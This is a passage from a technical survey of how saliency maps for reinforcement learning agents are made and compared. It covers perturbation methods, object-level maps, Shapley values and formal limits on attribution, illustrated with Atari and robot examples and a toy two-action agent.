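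The fish, however, stays almost as bright as the enemy. Erasing it doesn't affect Q(left) and only makes firing more attractive, which is the kind of effect K should discount. But D is only 0.22, so K is 0.82, and the harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller term, Δp. If two remaining actions start out equal, D can't exceed ln 2, and K can't fall below 0.59. With 30 equal alternatives, as there might be in a chess position, K can fall to 0.23. The correction is therefore likely to be weaker in an Atari game with a handful of actions than in chess. It is also debatable whether the fish should disappear at all, as with the pawn in the chess example.

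SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. In the two-action Seaquest example, where the Q-values differ by 0.04, erasing the enemy gives a score of 0.04. Multiplying all the Q-values by 100 would leave every choice unchanged but raise that score to 0.98. Puri and colleagues define the score as a number between 0 and 1, so SARFA cannot show features that count against the chosen action, because removing them would make Δp negative.

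### Random masks

Methods that alter one region at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. Suppose an agent flees if it sees either of two enemies. Hiding one leaves the other in view, so the output doesn't change and neither enemy appears on the map. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA ignores such dependencies.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once, in random combinations. The name stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, and the method was made for image classifiers. To produce one mask, they take a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 (visible) with probability p or to 0 (hidden). They enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crop it at a random offset. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens the hidden parts towards black. After N masks, the score of pixel λ is

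S(λ) = (1 / (N · E[M])) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ)

where f is the output to be explained, such as a Q-value, and E[M] is the average value of a mask. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smoothing, this is the average output over all the masks in which the pixel is visible.

In the case of the two enemies, suppose the output is 1 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise, and the masks hide each enemy half the time. The pixels of both enemies then score 1, and an irrelevant pixel scores 0.75. Both enemies stand out, but only the differences between scores are informative, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that the irrelevant pixel matters.

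Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking pixels independently, because small scattered changes can make a network's output vary erratically and because there would be an enormous number of possible masks. Even with the coarse grid, they used 4,000 masks for one classifier and 8,000 for another, and some maps were still noisy, especially for images with objects of different sizes.

### Superpixels and a fitted linear model

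Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which also hides random combinations but uses the results differently. A segmentation algorithm first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Each altered image z has a list z′ of ones and zeros that records which superpixels are present and which are greyed out. LIME then looks for weights w, one for each superpixel, that make a simple sum predict the network's output as well as possible:

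minimize Σ π(z) (f(z) − w · z′)², with π(z) = exp(−D(s, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the altered image and the original, and σ sets how quickly an altered image's influence declines as D grows. A limit on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. The weights are the saliency scores, and they can be positive or negative.

A weighted sum can't express a rule such as "flee if either enemy is present", though it can give both enemies a positive weight. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear model if the network behaves very irregularly near the image. They point out that the researcher can at least measure how badly the sum predicts the sampled outputs, a check that an occlusion map doesn't offer.

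A LIME map gives all the pixels in a superpixel the same score, so it can't distinguish a small ball from the background if the segmentation algorithm merges them. Huber and colleagues, who applied LIME to Atari frames, tried three segmentation algorithms with many settings and painted the missing superpixels black instead of grey.

### Optimized masks

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replace random sampling with a search for the most effective mask. Each pixel has a mask value m between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept), and Φ(x; m) is the image x after the deletion. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest deletion that lowers the output f as far as possible:

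m* = argmin λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(Φ(x; m))

The term ‖1 − m‖₁ adds up how much the mask deletes, and λ determines how heavily that counts. An opposite version, the "preservation game", looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the output high:

m* = argmin λ‖m‖₁ − f(Φ(x; m))

Deletion and preservation can produce different maps. If either of two enemies is enough to make the agent flee, deletion has to cover both, while preservation needs to keep only one. The result also depends on whether f is a Q-value or an advantage.

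The search follows gradients, so it requires access to the inside of the network, and it can exploit the network's weaknesses. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask should have deleted a pole but instead drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky that made the classifier fail. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. They therefore use a coarse mask that they enlarge and smooth, penalize abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, and shift the image by up to three pixels at random so that the mask can't depend on exact positions:

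min λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σᵤ ‖∇m(u)‖^β + E[f(Φ(shifted x; m))]

Here, ∇m(u) is the change in the mask around pixel u, β sets how strongly the penalty grows with that change, and E is the average over random shifts. Such a shift hardly matters for a photograph, but an agent may be more sensitive to it, since a difference of three pixels can determine whether a paddle reaches the ball or a submarine touches the edge of the screen.

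The table compares the number of passes for typical settings, leaving out the single run on the original image that some methods also need.

| Method | Setting | Passes for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Any image size | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | 84 × 84 frame, separate 4-pixel patches | 441 forward |
| Blur method, with or without SARFA | 80 × 80 frame, every fifth pixel | 256 forward |
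| RISE | Photographs | 4,000 or 8,000 forward |
| LIME | Atari frames, in the tests by Huber and colleagues | 1,000 to 3,000 forward |
| Optimized mask | Photographs, 300 search steps | about 300 forward, 300 backward |

### Patch size and replacement value

Patch size determines what counts as one feature. A one-pixel patch can hide a distant missile but removes only a speck of a large ship, so the network may still recognize the ship. A ten-pixel patch can hide both a ship and the missile beside it, so the map can't show which of them mattered. The blur method has a similar limit. Blurs centred several pixels away from a ball still affect it, so a ball two pixels wide produces a much wider spot on the map.

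The replacement value is what the researcher puts in place of the removed pixels. Fong and Vedaldi consider a constant colour, random noise and blur. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant by Zhou and colleagues that moves a patch of random pixel values across the image instead of the grey square.

The type of perturbation affects what the map measures. Many Atari games have a black background, so a black patch deletes objects and changes nothing where the screen is already empty. A grey patch also deletes objects, but it adds a grey block wherever it is placed. The map can therefore mark empty space as important if the agent reacts to the block as a possible obstacle. Blurring changes small objects and edges but has almost no effect in the middle of a large area of one colour. A blur map can therefore outline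 a wide wall and leave its interior blank, even if the agent depends on the whole wall.

Deleting things from an image or board doesn't show when the absence of something matters. In chess, a move may depend on an open file, a column with no pieces in the way, but there is nothing on those squares to remove. Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces to test this, although their implementation doesn't do so.

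Huber and colleagues found that blurring didn't make the maps reliable across different tests, although it should have reduced their dependence on an arbitrary colour. They conclude that each map shows how sensitive the agent is to one type of alteration. They advise researchers to decide what question the map should answer before choosing the replacement value, and to tune settings such as patch size systematically. Adjusting these settings until the map looks reasonable can produce a convincing map that doesn't accurately represent the agent.

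### Frames the agent never met in training

Training doesn't control how a network responds to images unlike those it was trained on, such as a game screen with a grey square in the middle. If the Q-value falls, it may be because the square hid an enemy or because the screen was unlike the training images. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may report a balloon if the visible part of a picture happens to be an oval on a plain background. Huber and colleagues observed that their Atari agents sometimes gave a completely covered frame a higher value than the real one, which the loss of useful information alone can't explain.

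Blurring reduces the problem because it adds no sharp edges and keeps the overall brightness of the region. But objects in Atari games have hard edges, so a blurred ball is also new to the agent. Blurring may also remove too little information. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse detail that remains. A feature may then get a low score even though the network relies on it.

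Reconstruction fills the region with what would probably be there if the object were missing. In a game with a fixed background, the researcher can copy the background pixels from another frame. With a changing background, a separate model has to generate them, and it may add misleading details or draw the object again.

A perturbed image can look realistic and still show an impossible situation. Puri and colleagues give the examples of Pong without a paddle and chess without a king, and they prohibit removing the king. Perturbations can also be inconsistent over time. If an agent receives four stacked frames and the ball is removed only from the latest, the ball seems to vanish in mid-flight. Removing it from all four avoids this contradiction but doesn't separate the effect of the ball's position from that of its motion. A similar conflict arises when the agent has an internal memory, which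 still holds information about the ball from earlier, unaltered frames.

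## How object maps are made

Patches, random masks and superpixels rarely match the things a reader would name in a frame, which is why object maps score whole objects instead. Li, Sycara and Iyer introduced the method in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which they first presented at a conference in 2017. It has four steps:

1. Find the objects in frame s.
2. Fill in one object O with background, which gives an altered frame s_O.
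3. Run the network on both frames and record Q(s, a) and Q(s_O, a) for the action a that the agent chose.
4. Give every pixel of O the difference between the two Q-values, keep the sign, and repeat for the next object.

Li and colleagues say that an object map takes 2k forward passes for k objects, but the original frame needs only one run, so k + 1 passes are enough. A frame with 20 objects takes 21 passes, compared with 257 for the blur method.

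### From templates to segmentation

Li and colleagues made a small template picture of each kind of object by hand and slid it across the frame. At each position they computed a normalized correlation coefficient, which in its standard form is

R = Σ T′I′ / √(Σ T′² · Σ I′²)

where T′ and I′ are the pixel values of the template and of the patch beneath it, each minus its own mean. R is 1 for a perfect match. They checked the detector on 100 frames from each of five games. It made no false detections, but it missed 4% of the objects in Freeway, 8% in Ms. Pac-Man and 12% in Riverraid. Iyer and colleagues kept both the templates and the scoring formula in 2018.

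Templates have to be made again for every game. Sundar replaced them with graph-based segmentation, which groups similar pixels without any picture of what to look for. Each pixel starts as its own component, with links to its eight neighbours. The weight w of a link is the difference in brightness between its two pixels. The algorithm goes through the links and merges the components C₁ and C₂ at either end if

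w < min(Int(C₁) + k/|C₁|, Int(C₂) + k/|C₂|)

Here |C| is the number of pixels in a component, and Int(C) is the largest weight in its minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all its pixels. Sundar set k to 300. Small components merge more easily. For example, two evenly coloured ten-pixel objects merge if their brightness differs by less than 30, but two evenly coloured 100-pixel objects merge only if it differs by less than 3. Any component smaller than five pixels then joins a neighbour.

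The methods also fill in objects differently. Li and colleagues paint the object in the background colour, while Sundar works inwards from its edge and replaces each pixel with a weighted average of known pixels nearby. The shape of the filled area matters too. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025), which scores objects for models that process pictures and text, warns that a mask that exactly matches an object's shape may leave a recognizable silhouette. A rectangle hides the silhouette but can cover part of a neighbouring object. As a compromise, the paper uses a rectangle but leaves the neighbour's pixels unchanged.

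Sundar justifies using objects as units with an experiment on adversarial noise. As he reduced the permitted strength ε of the noise, it disappeared from the background and remained only on objects. The experiment is weak evidence because his formula changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the same amount, ε. Reducing ε should therefore weaken the noise everywhere, so some other step, such as rounding, may have removed it from the background.

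### What the sign of a score means

Li and colleagues and Iyer and colleagues compute Q(s, a) − Q(s_O, a), so a "good" object has a positive score and a "bad" one a negative score. Sundar subtracts the other way round:

w = Q(s_O, a) − Q(s, a)

In his maps, a negative score, drawn darker, means that the object supports the action. The same score means the opposite under the other convention, so readers need to check which one a map uses.

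In one Ms. Pac-Man frame from Sundar's thesis, the agent goes left. In the object map, the pellets up and to the left of Pac-Man and a row below and to the right are dark, while those at the top are light. Erasing either dark group lowers Q(left), and erasing the light group raises it. An unsigned heat map could mark all three groups without showing this difference.

Sundar explains the lower-right row as part of a second route, down and then right. The row can still support "left" on the map, even though this route seems to be a reason to go down, as an example with invented numbers for a similar frame shows.

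| Pellets erased | Q(left) | Q(down) | Score, Li and colleagues | Score, Sundar | Unsigned score | Lead of "left" over "down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 9.6 | – | – | – | 0.4 |
| Upper left | 9.4 | 9.5 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Top | 10.3 | 9.9 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Lower right | 9.7 | 8.9 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The unsigned score can't distinguish the top pellets from the lower-right ones. The signed scores can, but their sign shows whether an object raises or lowers the reward the agent expects after going left. Pac-Man could go left first and eat the lower-right pellets later, so those pellets raise Q(left). But erasing them doubles the lead of "left", so they count against choosing it. A signed score of the advantage would show this.

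The sign also describes the agent's estimate rather than the rules of the game. Pellets earn points, so if erasing some of them raises a Q-value, the estimate may be wrong or the altered frame may be too different from the training frames. Signs are most useful for objects whose role changes. For example, a ghost is dangerous until Pac-Man eats a power pellet, which lets him eat the ghost. An unsigned map might mark the ghost equally in both situations.

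Reward scaling during training also affects the scores. Many Atari agents learn from clipped rewards, which count every reward above 1 as 1, so an agent may not learn that one object is worth more points than another. Li and colleagues instead divided rewards by the largest reward in the game.

Sundar also used signed scores to generate sentences. His program adds up the scores within 70 pixels of Pac-Man in each of eight directions and picks the objects that most support and most oppose the action. It then searches the maze to check whether Pac-Man is getting closer to them. For example, it generated a sentence saying that a pellet on the right strongly supports the action "Downright" and that Pac-Man is moving towards it. The program needs object names and game-specific rules, which segmentation doesn't supply.

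### What the detector leaves out

An object that the detector misses gets no score, which looks the same on the map as a score of zero. In one of Li and colleagues' frames, Pac-Man is to the right of a ghost and moves left, towards it. The map marks a bean beyond the ghost but not the ghost itself, and Li and colleagues conclude that the agent failed to notice the ghost. A missed detection is an unlikely explanation, because a second agent's map of the same frame marks the ghost. But the scores measure only each object's effect on Q(left), so the ghost may still have affected the Q-values of other actions.

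Merged objects cause a different error. If a ghost touches a pellet and the segmentation treats them as one object, one's negative effect can cancel the other's positive effect, making the pair look irrelevant.

Object maps often give background features no score. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) defines objects as small elements with which the agent can interact, which excludes the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The maze determines which moves are possible, so it may matter more than any pellet. On-screen text can also go unscored, because a detector without templates for digits can't score the points display, and OCAtari has a setting that filters such displays out. If an agent relied on the display, its map would then show only ghosts and pellets, and the agent would appear to play for sensible reasons. One precaution is to make a blur or occlusion map of the same frame and look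 for strong effects outside the detected objects.

### Removing objects in groups

Removing objects one at a time misses substitutes, just as hiding single regions does. It also gives each object full credit for an effect that requires several objects together. The table compares the earlier agent, which flees from either of two enemies, with one that flees only if it detects both. The output is 1 if the agent flees and 0 if it doesn't, and the middle columns show the drop in output after each removal.

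| Agent's rule | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either enemy is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both enemies are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

For the second agent, the two single-removal scores add up to 2, although the whole effect is only 1. Removing objects together reveals both problems: if removing a pair has more effect than the two single removals added together, the objects can substitute for each other, and if it has less, the agent needs them in combination. Testing every pair among 20 objects takes another 190 passes.

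Shapley values average an object's contribution over all the orders in which the objects could be put back into an empty scene:

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C))

The sum covers every group C that doesn't contain object i, and v(C) is the output when only the objects in C are present. The scores of all n objects add up to their joint effect. But the enemies score 0.5 under both rules, so Shapley values don't show whether objects are substitutes or work only together. An exact calculation also needs 2ⁿ runs, which is more than a million for 20 objects, so in practice researchers would have to sample.

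The result depends on what it means for an object to be missing. *ReShap* (2026), which explains policies through features of the state, follows *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* in averaging over the missing features instead of deleting them:

v(C) = E[π(a | S) | S_C = s_C]

This is the average probability of action a over situations in which the features in C have their actual values. Erasing a ghost shows what the agent would do if there were no ghost, whereas averaging shows what it would do on average if the ghost could be anywhere consistent with the rest of the scene. Averaging avoids impossible frames, but it requires knowing which situations are likely. It can also assign importance to an object that the network does not use, if that object's position indicates where a relevant one is.

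### Newer sources of objects

The Atari console's 128 bytes of memory contain information about the objects in the game. OCAtari decodes them into a list of each object's category, position, size and colour. It can also find objects by their known colours, which is about 50 times slower. Delfosse and colleagues compared the memory decoder with two neural networks that discover objects without labels. Over seven games, the decoder's average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false detections, was 94%, while the networks scored 77% and 31%.

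OCAtari was a tool for training and testing agents, but its list of objects can also be used for the first step of making an object map. The list gives boxes rather than outlines, and it includes objects that are hidden or blinking. A researcher would have to check that such an object is visible in at least one of the stacked frames, because otherwise there is nothing to erase.

Goel, Weng and Poupart (2018), in *Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to find objects from motion. The network takes two successive frames, predicts 20 masks and a shift for each, and is trained to reconstruct one frame from the other. The method needs no labels or templates, but it isn't designed to find static objects. It also split the paddle in Breakout into a left and a right part, because a small shift changes no pixels in the paddle's uniform middle. An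 object map based on these masks would erase the ends separately and leave the middle in place.

General segmentation models come pretrained. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) was trained on 11 million labelled images and can outline an object from a point, a box or a phrase. *Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning with Segment Anything Model* (2023) uses SAM to build agents. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) applies a related model, FastSAM, to Atari frames and reports accurate segmentation "in most cases", illustrated with five frames per game.

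Better segments can improve attribution. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested LIME on image classifiers whose relevant features were known. LIME passed a faithfulness test at both settings tested when it used SAM segments, but failed at one of them when it used segments from the graph-based algorithm that Sundar used. Because the test didn't involve agents, it doesn't establish that SAM would improve their maps.

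### Object attribution for robots and driving

Recent work applies object-level attribution to vision-language-action models, which are large networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, use it to find objects that distract a robot. The language model GPT-4o lists the objects that don't matter for the task, a segmentation model outlines them, and the program blurs each one. It then samples K sequences of actions for both the original and the blurred image and averages the distance between them:

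Δ = (1 / KT) Σₖ Σₜ √⟨w Δaₖₜ, Δaₖₜ⟩

Here Δa is the difference between two actions, T is the length of the sequence, and w sets which parts of the movement count. If Δ exceeds 2 millimetres, the program removes the object from the robot's input.

This score has no sign because it measures only how far the movement changed, not whether the object made it better or worse. Two random samples from the same image can differ, so even an irrelevant object tends to get a positive score, which makes the threshold essential. Hancock and colleagues report that the full system raised success rates by 20 to 40%, but the system doesn't score the objects that the task requires.

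Studies from 2026 have measured how hiding objects affects performance on whole tasks. In *VLA-Trace*, replacing the target object with background caused the largest average drop in performance for two models, 76 points for π0.5 and 60 for OpenVLA-OFT. For a third, OpenVLA, hiding the whole robot lowered performance more than hiding the target (69 points against 48). *See like a Robot* adds a control that the Atari object maps lacked. Hiding the robot and the target lowered success, but hiding any area of that size might have done the same, so the researchers also tried moving the mask to an irrelevant place and, separately, hiding an equal number of scattered pixels. Success stayed higher in both cases, at 51.5% and 52.5%.

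*OGAM* (2026) scores objects without removing them. It computes gradient-weighted attention for each image patch, scales the values so that they add up to 1, and sums them over each object's mask. The shares are unsigned and favour large objects. If attention were uniform, an object covering a fifth of the image would get a share of 0.2. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) removes inputs in groups and reruns the robot's task after each change, which captures later consequences, but its units are types of input in different phases of a task, not objects.

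*Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020), an earlier driving study, addresses two weaknesses of simple removal. It removes one road user from every past frame in the sequence and checks whether the predicted behaviour changes to "Go". Its model was also trained on frames with objects blacked out, so the altered frames resemble its training data. A finished agent would have to be retrained to use this solution, and the retrained agent may rely on different features.

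### Agents that take objects as input

Li and colleagues drew object maps of ordinary pixel-based agents and also trained agents that receive information about objects directly. These agents have an extra input channel for each kind of object, in which the object's pixels are 1 and all others are 0. The channels raised one agent's average Ms. Pac-Man score from 2,029 to 2,453. To remove a ghost from such an agent's input, a researcher has to clear it from both the picture and its channel. Iyer and colleagues' user study used maps of an agent of this kind, so it did not test maps of a purely pixel-based agent.

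Other agents receive only part of the image or a list of segments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) masks out the background before the frame reaches the network, and *SegDAC* (2025) uses a short list of words such as "robot" and "cube" to divide each frame into a varying number of segments. In both, the researcher knows which objects or segments the agent received. With a pixel-based agent, the researcher defines the objects, and the network may respond instead to an edge or to a pattern that spans two of them.

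An agent's relevance scores can be wrong even when its architecture divides the scene into objects. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) trains an agent to estimate how likely each object is to be relevant to its policy and to its value prediction. In one object-reaching task, the target and the parts of the robot received the highest scores for the policy. But the paper shows a case where the model gave a background object a high score.

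## Where the three kinds of map must differ: a worked example and formal results

Gradient, perturbation and object maps can disagree about an agent even when the researcher computes each one correctly. The reasons are easiest to follow in a toy agent with two actions, whose whole computation fits in two lines:

Q(left) = 4·min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 2x₃ + 3x₄

Q(right) = 1 + 2x₃

Each input is a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). x₁ and x₂ are two pixels of a ball, x₃ is a score display and x₄ is a background pixel. Because of the min term, one white ball pixel is enough for the agent to detect the ball, and a second adds nothing. In the frame (1, 1, 1, 0), the ball and the display are white and the background is black. Q(left) is 6 and Q(right) is 3, so the agent goes left.

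### Six maps of one frame

All removals in the table paint pixels black. The last three maps remove the ball's two pixels together and give both the same score.

| Map | Output explained | x₁ (ball) | x₂ (ball) | x₃ (display) | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Q(left) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | Q(left) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Q(left) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
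| Object map | Q(left) | 4 | 4 | 2 | – |
| Squared distance, whole objects | Both Q-values | 8 | 8 | 4 | – |
| SARFA, whole objects | Left compared with right | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | – |

Removing the whole ball lowers Q(left) from 6 to 2 and leaves Q(right) at 3, so the agent goes right instead. Removing the display lowers both Q-values by 2 and doesn't affect the choice. A map that explains why the agent went left rather than right should therefore highlight the ball and not the display. Only the SARFA map does this, while the gradient and single-pixel occlusion maps leave the ball blank.

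The squared distance is ½(4² + 0²) = 8 for the ball and ½(2² + 2²) = 4 for the display. For SARFA, removing the ball lowers the softmax proportion of "left" from 0.95 to 0.27, so Δp is 0.68. With two actions there is only one alternative, whose share of the alternatives is always 1, so K is 1 and the score is 2 × 0.68 / 1.68 = 0.81. Removing the display leaves the difference between the Q-values at 3, so Δp is zero.

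### Why the maps disagree

The gradient misses the ball because of saturation. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2, well above the limit of 1, so slightly dimming either pixel has no effect. SmoothGrad helps only if the noise is strong enough to bring the sum below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, its result is practically the same as the plain gradient. With 0.5, each ball pixel scores about 0.31, still far below the display's score of 2.

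Occlusion misses the ball because the patch hides only one of its two pixels, and the other is enough for the agent. A patch that covers both gives a drop of 4. Changing the scoring formula doesn't help, since the squared distance and SARFA also give each ball pixel zero if the pixels are removed one at a time. RISE, which uses random masks, does find the ball. If each pixel is independently visible half the time, RISE gives 5 to each ball pixel and to the display, and 4 to the background.

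The replacement value can make the ball seem unimportant even when the patch is the right size. A grey patch with brightness 0.5 over both ball pixels leaves their sum at 1, so Q(left) stays at 6 and the ball scores zero. The same grey on the background pixel raises Q(left) by 1.5. A researcher using grey would conclude that the background matters and the ball doesn't, whereas one using black would conclude the opposite.

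The gradient's score of 3 for the background is still correct. Brightening that pixel fully would raise Q(left) to 9, so the agent would respond strongly if something bright appeared there. Black occlusion can't show this because the pixel is already black.

The display appears in most of the maps because it affects the agent's estimate of how well the game is going, though not which action it prefers. Explaining the advantage removes the display, but the gradient still misses the ball. For "left", the gradient of the advantage is (0, 0, 0, 1.5), which marks only the background. Integrated gradients applied to Q(left) − Q(right) give (2, 2, 0, 0), which marks only the ball. If the state value is defined as the largest Q-value, removing the ball lowers it only from 6 to 3, because the agent can switch to "right".

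### From a small change to a large one

The link between gradient and perturbation maps is the directional derivative, which is the rate at which an output changes as the image moves in one particular direction. If a perturbation moves the image x a distance h in direction v, then for small h

Q(x + hv, a) − Q(x, a) ≈ h ∇Q(x, a) · v

For the display, the gradient's prediction is exact for a change of any size, because the toy agent's Q-values are linear in x₃. Dimming the display by h lowers Q(left) by 2h, and blacking it out lowers Q(left) by 2.

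The approximation fails for the ball. Dimming both pixels by h has no effect until h reaches 0.5. Above 0.5, Q(left) is 8h − 4 below its original value, and the agent switches to "right" once h exceeds 0.875. The gradient at the original frame predicts no drop in Q(left) for any h.

This also limits how Greydanus and colleagues relate their blur score to a directional gradient. If the display is removed, the gradients of the two Q-values predict a squared distance of 4, which matches the actual score. For the ball, they predict 0, but the actual score is 8. The interpretation is accurate if the network is almost linear between the sharp and the blurred frame.

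For a large change, the exact relation adds up the directional derivatives along the whole path from the altered image x′ to the original:

Q(x, a) − Q(x′, a) = ∫₀¹ ∇Q(x′ + t(x − x′), a) · (x − x′) dt

Integrated gradients split this integral among the pixels. If the baseline is the frame with only the ball erased, (0, 0, 1, 0), the pixels score 2, 2, 0 and 0, which add up to the ball's object score of 4. An object's score for Q(left) therefore equals the sum of integrated gradients over its pixels if the baseline is the frame with that object removed.

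### What completeness guarantees

That the scores add up to a known total is a property called completeness. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define it as

Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where Φⱼ is the score of feature j, f is the output to be explained and X is drawn from a baseline. The baseline may be one image or a whole set of training examples. Integrated gradients are complete, and so are the Shapley values that SHAP, a popular software package, estimates. In the toy example, the integrated gradients add up to 6, which is Q(left) for the frame minus Q(left) for a black screen. The plain gradients add up to 5 and the occlusion scores to 2, and neither total has any such meaning.

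Completeness rules out a map that leaves part of the total unexplained, but it barely constrains individual scores. The scores (6, 0, 0, 0) would also be complete. The integrated gradients from a white baseline, (0, 0, 0, −3), are complete too, and their total is −3 because Q(left) is 9 for a white screen. They give the ball and the display scores of zero.

A complete map can also divide up the wrong total. In Wang and colleagues' Seaquest agent, if a black screen had a Q-value near zero, a complete map of the chosen action's Q-value would mostly distribute points that did not affect the choice. A map of the difference between two actions' Q-values avoids this and can still be complete.

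### Equal scores, different behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a person can infer from a feature's score how the model responds when that feature changes near the actual input. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

Suppose the display in the toy agent contributes h(x₃) to Q(left) instead of 2x₃, and consider three versions of the agent, each with a different h. In all three, h is 0 when the display is black and 2 when it is white.

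| Agent | How the contribution changes as the display brightens | Integrated gradient | Plain gradient at x₃ = 1 | Effect of slight dimming on Q(left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises steadily from 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 | Falls |
| B | Rises to 2 at half brightness, then stays there | 2 | 0 | None |
| C | Rises to 3 at half brightness, then falls to 2 | 2 | −2 | Rises |

Integrated gradients give the same score each time because they depend only on the total change between black and white. Black occlusion also gives 2 for all three, so an incomplete method can have the same problem.

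The theorem generalizes this. A reader uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the output responds to this feature" and "it doesn't". Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting that there is none, each taken for the worst case among the possible models. For any decision rule based only on the score,

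specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee a better combination than guessing. The proof constructs models that behave in the chosen ways near the input and differ farther away just enough to receive identical scores. It requires a baseline that extends outside the neighbourhood of interest and a model class rich enough to contain these models. ReLU networks can meet the second condition, so the result can apply to a DQN even though it chooses actions instead of labels.

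But the theorem is about what a score can guarantee across a class of models, whereas a researcher has one trained agent, and training might rarely produce the cases where the score fails. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of curves with randomly drawn coefficients, the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether scores revealed the direction or strength of a feature's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on the three image datasets.

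The image results have limited relevance to agents. The researchers tested classifiers and treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people who look at an agent's map usually want to know about an object, such as a ball or an enemy. The theorem also covers groups of features, so the problem can in theory still occur with objects, but the experiments don't measure how often it would.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can reliably distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if the changes are small enough. For example, the toy agent's zero gradient for the ball correctly indicates that dimming the ball slightly has no effect. This is of limited use to someone who wants to know what would happen without the ball.

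Their remedy is to define the question and then run the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in a feature, and the researcher wants to detect an effect of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. With n randomly chosen values, a simple test never reports an effect where there is none, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the effect of a single feature with 92% probability. For ten features that can vary independently, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. Explaining every frame of a 2,000-frame video that way would take 40 million runs. Treating a ball as one feature and dimming all its pixels together takes far fewer runs, but it tests only that kind of change.

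### Pixels or groups

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also gives formal support for scoring pixels in groups. It proves that standard feature attribution fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, which are simpler than the functions in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. It also proves a positive result for attributions that score groups.

Suppose the scores of any pixels removed from the toy agent's input should add up to the drop in Q(left). Removing either ball pixel alone causes no drop, so each should score 0, but removing both causes a drop of 4, so their scores should add up to 4. No pair of scores satisfies all three conditions. Scoring each pixel 4/3 minimizes the largest error, but all three predictions are then wrong by 4/3. If the ball is treated as one unit, scores of 4 for the ball and 2 for the display give the exact drop for every removal,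 including the drop of 6 when both are removed.

This works only because the grouping matches the agent's computation. If a detector merged the ball with the display, the pair would score 6, and the map would no longer show which of the two objects determines the action.

### Shapley values for actions, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues first ask what a score should explain, then derive Shapley values for reinforcement learning from four axioms that only Shapley values satisfy together. The scores must add up to the total effect (efficiency, also called completeness), combine linearly when two policies are mixed, be equal for features with equal effects in every combination, and be zero for a feature that never has an effect.

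The framework applies this rule to three different functions of the known features C:

- For behaviour, the function is the average probability of the action, as in the earlier formula for object maps.
- For outcomes, it is the reward the agent would actually collect if it acted with those probabilities in the current situation and followed its normal policy everywhere else.
- For predictions, it is the average estimated state value over the situations the agent visits in which the features in C have their current values.

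The three kinds of map give different scores for the toy agent. We treat the ball and display as single features, keep the background black, and assume that the Q-values are accurate and the agent doesn't return to the same frame. In one game, the ball and display each appear half the time, independently. In another, they always appear together or not at all. The table shows the scores for the frame in which both are present.

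| Explained quantity | Independent: ball | Independent: display | Together: ball | Together: display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "left" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
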